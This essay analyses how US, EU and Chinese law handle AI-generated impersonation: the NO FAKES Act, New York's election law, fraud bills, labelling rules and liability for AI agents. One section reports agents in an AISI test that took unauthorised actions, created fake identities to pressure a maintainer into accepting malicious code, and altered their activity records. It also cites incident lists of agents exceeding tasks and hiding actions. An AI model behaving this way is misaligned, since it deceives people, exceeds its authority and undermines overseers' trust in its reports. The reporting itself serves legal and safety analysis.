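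That changes if the developer learns about a particular user. If Petrie's lawyer sends a chatbot company proof that someone is using an account to write fake emails in her name, and the company keeps serving that account, she has a much stronger argument that it knowingly helped. Liability under the FTC's proposed rule for suppliers would depend on similar knowledge.

A developer may be held to know about content that only its software has reviewed. In *Bouck*, Meta pointed out that no person had reviewed the advertisements, but the judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use automated review. He let the claims for negligence and aiding fraud go ahead, though the securities ruling later ended the case. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too superficially with the difficult problem of when a company knows something that only its software has processed.

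Developers also face claims over worse harms than impersonation. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence. If the court rejects it, fraud victims will probably cite the ruling, although a duty to prevent a killing would not necessarily extend to a false email.

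### When an agent signs the name unasked

Suppose a consultant tells an AI agent to get a city council committee to postpone a vote on rent control. The agent emails the committee's staff as Joan Petrie, warning of a damaging column if the vote goes ahead. The consultant never suggested this and doesn't know about it.

If a human assistant had done the same, the assistant would probably be guilty of forgery and criminal impersonation. But both crimes require a person with the necessary intent, and an AI agent isn't a person. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a dispute over an AI shopping assistant, the Ninth Circuit held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" under the federal computer hacking statute, and that its users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site. The court expressly limited its ruling to that statute and left tort claims open (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions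 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

Treating the agent as the consultant's tool makes the email his act but doesn't supply the intent he lacked, so he would probably be guilty of neither crime. He could be convicted if he had read the draft and let the agent send it, or had told the agent to use any journalist's name that might work. Courts also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), he must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That might cover a consultant who switched off the agent's activity reports after catching it impersonating people, but it would not cover one who merely failed to supervise it.

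Carelessness more easily leads to liability under civil law. In many states, a private person whose reputation the email harmed could win a libel case against the consultant by proving negligence, though Petrie, as a public figure, would have to prove more. The FTC could also sue a company under its impersonation rule if the company's sales agent posed as another firm's employee, regardless of the company's intent. Most states already accept that software can form a binding contract without human review, so holding users responsible for their agents' messages would not be radical. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Goldman says a provider that does enough to help its users might itself become the responsible party, though nobody knows how much help would be enough.

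There is good evidence that agents sometimes deceive people unasked. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in July 2026 in which several models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent that nobody had told to deceive anyone tried to add malicious code to a public software project, created several fake identities, and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

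The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some runs gave the agents the false impression that they could not succeed legitimately. AISI's account also does not mention an agent signing a real person's name. But an agent that invents several supporters to win an argument might well use a real person's name if that would be more persuasive.

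In cases like this, the agent's logs will often be the best evidence of who intended what. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. So a prosecutor who gets the logs should usually be able to tell whether the consultant asked for Petrie's name or the agent chose it.

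## Deepfake laws and bills that cover text

Most American deepfake laws would not apply to a fake email from Joan Petrie, because legislators usually define a deepfake as a picture or a recording. A few laws and bills do include text. They would add little to the payroll email or the fake confession of plagiarism, which forgery, fraud and libel law already cover. Older American law does much worse with some other cases:

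- Someone with no link to a rival campaign emails a mayoral candidate's supporters, in her name, to say she has withdrawn.
- A free website puts Petrie's byline on a dull but accurate essay.
- A novelist loses sales to cheap AI imitations that carry an honest label.
- A social network leaves up a fake post in Petrie's name.
- An AI agent signs her name without its user's knowledge.

A new law helps with text only if it covers cases like these, which existing law doesn't. Otherwise it duplicates an existing offence. Either way, it may burden people who write lawfully.

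| Law or bill | What it covers | Would it reach a plain email? |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, US Senate bill, 2026 | Voice and visual likeness | No |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, US Senate bill, 2025 | Audio and visual media | No |
| Pennsylvania's digital forgery offence, 2025 | Images and voice recordings | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act, 2024 | Images, video and audio | No |
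| New York Election Law, section 14-106(5) | Images, video, audio and text | Perhaps |
| QUIET Act, US House bill, 2025 | Automated calls and text messages | No, only messages to phones |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act, US House bill, 2025 | Fraud in any medium | Yes, if it is part of a fraud |
| California's Assembly Bill 316, 2025 | Lawsuits over harm from AI | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Images, audio, video and text | Yes, with a hidden mark |
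| China's labelling rules, 2025 | Text, images, audio and video | Yes |

A deepfake law can reasonably leave out text when existing law already covers it. Pennsylvania added its new offence alongside an ordinary forgery offence that already covers any writing that falsely passes as another person's, so the state had more reason to pass a new law for fake recordings than for fake letters.

### What counts as a digital replica

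The NO FAKES Act, the best-known federal proposal, would give every individual a property right in digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. The version of May 2026 was the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended that version, and the amended text is in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

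A replica has to be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must also be part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not really perform or appear. An email is arguably a transmission, but it contains no voice or likeness. A court would almost certainly reject an argument from Petrie's lawyer that "voice" includes a columnist's writing style, as it does in ordinary speech, because the surrounding text all concerns recordings and performances.

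Whether she has a claim can therefore depend on the medium. Suppose someone has a model write the post in which Petrie says that the tenants of a Bronx building deserved to lose their homes. If he publishes it as text, she has no claim under the bill. If he publishes a clip of her cloned voice reading the same words, knowing she hasn't agreed to it, he owes her at least $5,000. If he puts the text under an AI-made portrait of her, she can sue over the portrait, and a platform that gets her complaint will probably remove the whole post. The bill wouldn't cover her real photograph from the newspaper, because she did pose for it.

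The bill may also miss some fakes its sponsors have in mind. Sen. Marsha Blackburn presents it partly as a measure against scammers in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). But the bill applies to making a replica available to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a voicemail in a cloned voice sent to one payroll clerk. Wire fraud law covers that voicemail anyway.

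Two years earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office had asked Congress for a law protecting everyone, famous or not, from the knowing distribution of unauthorised replicas (*Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). The Office, too, was responding to fake videos, images and audio recordings.

### Remedies for recordings but not for writing

The bill offers the remedies a victim of fake text most needs. An individual who violates it would owe $5,000 per work, and a company that isn't an online service would owe $25,000. If the victim's actual losses plus the violator's profits came to more, she could claim those instead. A winning plaintiff would also recover her legal fees, and a court could add punitive damages for wilful violations. By comparison, California's publicity statute sets minimum damages of $750, and New York's sets no minimum.

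The bill would give platforms a strong reason to act on complaints. After receiving a proper notice, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible, and one that mainly hosts users' uploads would also have to remove later copies of the same file. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. It couldn't rely on Section 230, because the bill's text classifies it as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 doesn't apply to those laws.

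A victim could also find out who posted the replica without suing. She would send a court clerk a copy of her notice and a sworn declaration, and the clerk would have to issue a subpoena for the poster's identity. For a written post, Petrie would instead have to sue a John Doe and satisfy a judge that her claim has some substance.

If Congress added text to the bill, some of its enforcement provisions would work badly. Platforms would find later copies by matching a digital fingerprint, but a model can reword a post so that nothing matches. The subpoena would be riskier because it could be used to unmask anonymous critics. Most people can tell whether a video shows their own face, but almost anyone could claim in good faith that a critic was imitating their prose, and a clerk would have to issue a subpoena on that claim.

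The bill handles toolmakers better. It would make a company liable for a product that it designs mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, or promotes for that purpose. It would protect other products that can make replicas. The FTC's proposed rule on suppliers, which would cover text, leaves much more doubt about whether the maker of a general-purpose model would be liable. A legislature that wanted to target tools for posing as other companies' executives by email could borrow the bill's provisions on toolmakers.

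### Exceptions and the useless disclaimer

The bill exempts news and public affairs, documentary and biographical works, fleeting uses, and "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The committee also added protection for people who make a replica that resembles someone purely by coincidence, but only if the person it resembles is unknown or the voice or likeness has no commercial value.

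A disclaimer is no defence, so a company that sells a cloned voice is still liable if it prints "not authorised" under the player. Publicity law treats the use of Petrie's name in roughly the same way, but a clear enough label takes a text outside forgery and impersonation law.

If Congress added "writing style" to the definition of a replica and changed nothing else, the law would help the novelist who is losing sales to labelled imitations, whom almost no existing law protects. It would also cover a student who posts an exercise in Petrie's style, even with a clear statement that Petrie didn't write it, unless a court accepted the exercise as scholarship. A new writer whose natural style resembled Petrie's would have to rely on the requirement that a violator know the replica is unauthorised, because the exception for coincidence would not cover a resemblance to a columnist as well known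 as Petrie.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Tell Congress* (2026) describes the bill as a property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style". The bill's definition covers look and voice but doesn't mention style.

### Whether fraud and libel law are enough

Several critics think the NO FAKES Act is unnecessary. FIRE points out that most states' right of publicity already covers commercial replicas, and it prefers existing fraud and defamation law to new statutes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the bill extends to everyone a right that mostly concerns advertising and celebrities. EFF's *NO FAKES Act One Pager (June 2025)* (2025), written about the previous version of the bill, is more moderate, accepting that replicas cause real harm and that Congress might fill gaps with "targeted, proportionate fixes".

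Their best argument, made by Cato, is that platforms will get too many notices to review and so will remove whatever anyone complains about, including parody. The bill does set a penalty of at least $25,000 for a notice that knowingly misrepresents the facts or that the sender never considered in good faith. But a user who wants a post restored has to sign a statement in front of a notary, give a name and address, and accept being sued in federal court. Many satirists would let the post go, and anonymous ones would have to identify themselves to get it back.

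The critics' argument is stronger for text than for recordings. A fake email usually works because of a false name, and there are many old laws against false names. But fraud and libel law don't cover several of the cases listed above. For example, an accurate essay doesn't defame anyone, and a false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn doesn't take anyone's money. EFF's test for a new law suits these cases, because a narrow law could address the withdrawal email without creating a property right.

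### State law and the stalled bill

The NO FAKES Act would override some state claims about replicas in expressive works such as films and songs. It would leave in place state law as it stood on January 2, 2025, and state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Because the override covers only voice and visual likeness, it would not affect Julia Angwin's claims over her name or any state's forgery and impersonation laws. States could also still pass new laws on falsely signed text after the act took effect.

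The negotiations over the NO FAKES Act may affect AI text more than the bill itself would. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the act and online safety measures for children. A broad enough block could override New York's election law, which names AI, but would be less likely to affect a forgery statute that doesn't mention technology.

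The Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on June 18, 2026. But Complete Music Update (2026) reported that three Republicans on the committee raised free-speech concerns, including Ted Cruz, who doubted whether parody had enough protection.

On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz blocked this by objecting, as any senator can. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the AI images that President Trump shares, or satire like The Onion's, might break the law. The co-sponsor Chris Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". By early December there were no reports that either chamber had passed it. If neither does before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

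### New York's election law and the fake withdrawal

New York's election deepfake law is unusual because it expressly lists text. Section 14-106 of the Election Law, *Political communication*, defines "materially deceptive media" as "any image, video, audio, text" or other technological representation of speech or conduct that meets three conditions. It must be so convincing that a reasonable person cannot distinguish it "visually or audibly" from reality, it must depict something that did not happen or that happened quite differently, and it must be made with software, AI or other technology.

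Anyone who knowingly publishes a political communication containing such media must disclose that it does. The fake email from the mayoral candidate seems at first to fit the law, because it is text and describes a withdrawal that never happened. An ordinary email program meets the software condition, so the law would apply even if the impostor had typed every word himself. The same section requires campaign committees to file copies of emails they send to 500 or more members of the public, so a mass email probably counts as a political communication.

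It is unclear what it means for an email to be visually indistinguishable from reality. A court could ask whether the message looks like a real one from the campaign, in which case a careful fake with the right logo and layout qualifies. Or it could decide that the law is about media that appear to show an event, in which case a sentence announcing a withdrawal doesn't qualify, because it doesn't look like the event. Courts try not to make a word in a statute pointless, and the word "text" therefore favours the first reading. The impostor would answer that "text" still has a purpose on the second reading, because it covers forged documents inside a picture or a video.

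The law's disclosure rules also have no wording for text. The prescribed label for visual media is "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated", and the law has separate rules for sound. That label would be false on a plain email, which contains no image, video or audio. An honest campaign could use other wording, but an impostor would not disclose anything.

Even if the candidate gets past all this, she may not be able to sue, because the law gives a claim to a candidate "whose voice or likeness appears" in the media. The email contains her name, but New York's publicity statute lists name, likeness and voice separately, which suggests that the legislature would have mentioned names here if it had meant to include them. If the impostor added her campaign portrait to the email, her likeness would appear and she could probably sue.

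A candidate who can sue gets a fast hearing. She can ask for court costs, legal fees and an order stopping distribution, but not damages. She has to prove the deception by clear and convincing evidence. An order would do little about an email that has already reached its readers. Petrie isn't a candidate, so she would have no claim if someone published a fake column in which she endorsed the candidate's rival.

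The law therefore may fall just short of covering the withdrawal email. How much it duplicates existing law depends on whether losing votes to a false announcement counts as an injury, which New York's courts haven't settled. A prosecutor could charge the sender with criminal impersonation on the theory that he meant to injure the candidate. In *Golb* the Court of Appeals accepted injury to reputation, but lost votes would be a new kind of injury.

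The law puts little burden on lawful writing. It exempts satire and parody without requiring a label, and it applies only to people who know the media are deceptive. It also treats flattering and hostile fakes alike, so it avoids one of the faults that led judges to rule against the California and Montana laws.

### The Assembly's proposed ban

New York had apparently not changed the subdivision by March 2026, since a bill from that month quotes it and cites only two 2024 laws as its source. The bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law* (2026) (A10715), would keep the duty to disclose and add a ban. The ban would run from the first day candidates can collect petition signatures until the day after the election. During that period, nobody could knowingly publish a political communication containing deceptive media without the written consent of the people depicted,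 if the purpose was to influence the result.

This would be a modest improvement for text, because a ban needs no label and the awkward wording would stop mattering during the campaign. But the bill corrects a pronoun in the definition and otherwise leaves it unchanged, and the right to sue would still belong only to a candidate whose voice or likeness appears. To cover the withdrawal email, the drafters would have to add "or whose name" to that clause and replace "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality" with a test of whether a reasonable reader would believe the candidate sent the message.

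The bill would also restrict more legitimate speech. Under the present law, a voter who knowingly forwards a fake with a note warning his friends has to label it. Under the bill, he could be banned from forwarding it at all, because the exception for warnings covers only people who work for news organisations. He could argue that he wasn't trying to influence the result, but candidates' supporters who expose fakes usually are. Judges have also been skeptical of bans in this area, and a disclosure requirement is easier to defend.

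The bill went to the Assembly's election law committee, with no reported progress since. It would take effect on January 1, 2027, but New York's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, and unfinished bills lapse then.

Other states mostly avoid these puzzles by leaving text out. Florida's 2024 law falls in between. It covers images, video, audio, graphics "or other digital content" made with generative AI, but only in political advertising and only if the content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. Its disclaimer mentions generative AI but no particular medium, so it would at least make sense under an email.

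### Heavier penalties for fraud with AI

Some members of Congress want to keep existing crimes as they are but increase the penalties when the criminal uses AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI. It would also add a penalty for using AI to impersonate a federal official.

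The bill covers text because wire fraud law does, but it covers no case that existing law doesn't. The fake finance chief who asks for $48,000 already risks 20 years in prison for wire fraud and two more for aggravated identity theft. The bill would also burden almost no lawful writing, since a defendant must first be guilty of fraud.

To get the extra penalty, a prosecutor would have to prove that the fraudster used a model. A detector is unlikely to prove this for a three-line email, though prompts or account records might if investigators find them. Many ordinary people now draft their emails with AI, so the penalty would also stop distinguishing the worst fraudsters from the rest. If the concern is that a model lets one person cheat thousands, federal sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences for larger losses and more victims.

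The QUIET Act, which Representative Eric Sorensen introduced in 2025, would require a disclosure at the start of an automated call or text message that uses AI to imitate a human being. It would also double the maximum penalties for illegal calls and texts in which the sender uses AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value.

The phrase "cause harm" is useful because it doesn't require a scheme to get money. If the false announcement of the candidate's withdrawal were sent as a mass text that also broke telephone law in some other way, the sender would face double penalties. The bill would not cover the same announcement sent by email. A shop that uses a model to answer customers' texts in a friendly tone might have to disclose this each time, which is a small burden and probably a welcome one. As of early December 2026, there were no reports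 that Congress had passed either bill.

### When a defendant blames the model

Two states, one of them Utah, have addressed the narrower worry that people will escape liability by saying the AI did it. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a person can be guilty of an offence that they commit with a model's help or intentionally prompt a model to commit. A business also cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the false statement. The law is useful for reassuring prosecutors, but a forger who used a model was very likely already guilty before it passed.

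California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers text and any other output of an AI system.

If Petrie sued in California, the consultant whose agent emailed a council committee as her without being asked couldn't get the case dismissed by saying that the agent had acted alone. But she would still have to prove fault, and since he knew nothing about the email, she would probably lose. The new law would do more for a private person, who has to prove only carelessness. It puts almost no burden on lawful writers, because it matters only when someone has suffered a legal wrong.

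### The European Union's labels

The EU requires labels on machine-written text instead of punishing particular uses of it. The requirement, Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since August 2, 2026, though providers of systems already on the market got extra time to comply with part of it. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

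Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with ordinary editing are exempt. One way to mark text is with a watermark, which nudges the model's word choices into a pattern that software can recognise. A short email has too few words to show the pattern reliably, and rewording the text with another model can destroy it.

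Even if a mark survived, it would show only that a model composed the email. Petrie's payroll office needs to know whether she sent it, and she may well use a model for her own correspondence.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deep fakes, but the act's definition of "deep fake" covers only images, audio and video. Under a separate rule, professional users who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They don't have to if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

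The rule would have an odd effect on Petrie's cases:

- The email about the candidate's withdrawal is a private message to supporters, so its sender probably hasn't published anything.
- The trade magazine that invented a quotation from her presumably had an editor who read the article. It would need no label, even though nobody checked the quotation.
- The anonymous essay on rent control is about a matter of public interest, so its publisher would have to label it unless he had reviewed it and taken responsibility. He could satisfy the rule with "AI-generated" and never mention the columnist he imitated.
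- The dull zoning essay could appear with Petrie's byline at the top and an accurate label at the bottom. Readers would conclude that she had used AI.

In each case the label concerns how someone produced the text, but the harm comes from a false belief about who is responsible for it. The European rule is better suited to websites that publish large amounts of machine-written news that no one has read. It duplicates little existing law, and its exemption for reviewed text keeps the burden on newspapers low. The burden would be heavier for a small professional blog that publishes unreviewed summaries.

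California chose to leave text out of its AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. An American law that forced writers to label their prose would face a First Amendment challenge, because the government would be telling people what to say about their own work.

### China's labels and logs

China's rules cover text more extensively than any in Europe or the United States. Its provisions on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, cover text generation and explicitly include converting the style of a text. They require a person's separate consent before anyone uses these services to edit that person's face or voice, but they have no such requirement for a person's writing style.

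Since September 2025, further measures have required chatbots and writing tools to show a visible notice or symbol in or around the text they generate. These tools must also put a hidden label in the file, including the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when a post is or may be machine-made. People who post AI text must declare it, and the measures prohibit maliciously removing or forging a label.

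A user can still ask for text without the visible label. The provider may agree if it explains the user's responsibilities and keeps records for at least six months. Someone who wants to send a fake confession can therefore get text without the visible label, but the records could help trace him because Chinese services must also verify their users' real identities.

The hidden reference number and the provider's records could help police find out who wrote a fake, a problem the American measures don't address. The number will often be missing, because it is stored in the file and is lost when someone copies the words into an email. Police who suspected a particular service could still search its records. But those records also cover every novelist, dissident and anonymous critic who uses the same tool. American courts protect anonymous speech partly to prevent this, so a legislature in the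 United States could not simply copy the system, and many people would not want it to.

The website that put Petrie's name on a dull essay would face more legal trouble in China than in New York, mainly because of the Civil Code rather than the AI rules. Article 1014, in force since 2021, prohibits misappropriating or impersonating another person's name, and it doesn't require commercial use or damage to reputation. The website's owner would be just as liable if he had written the essay himself.
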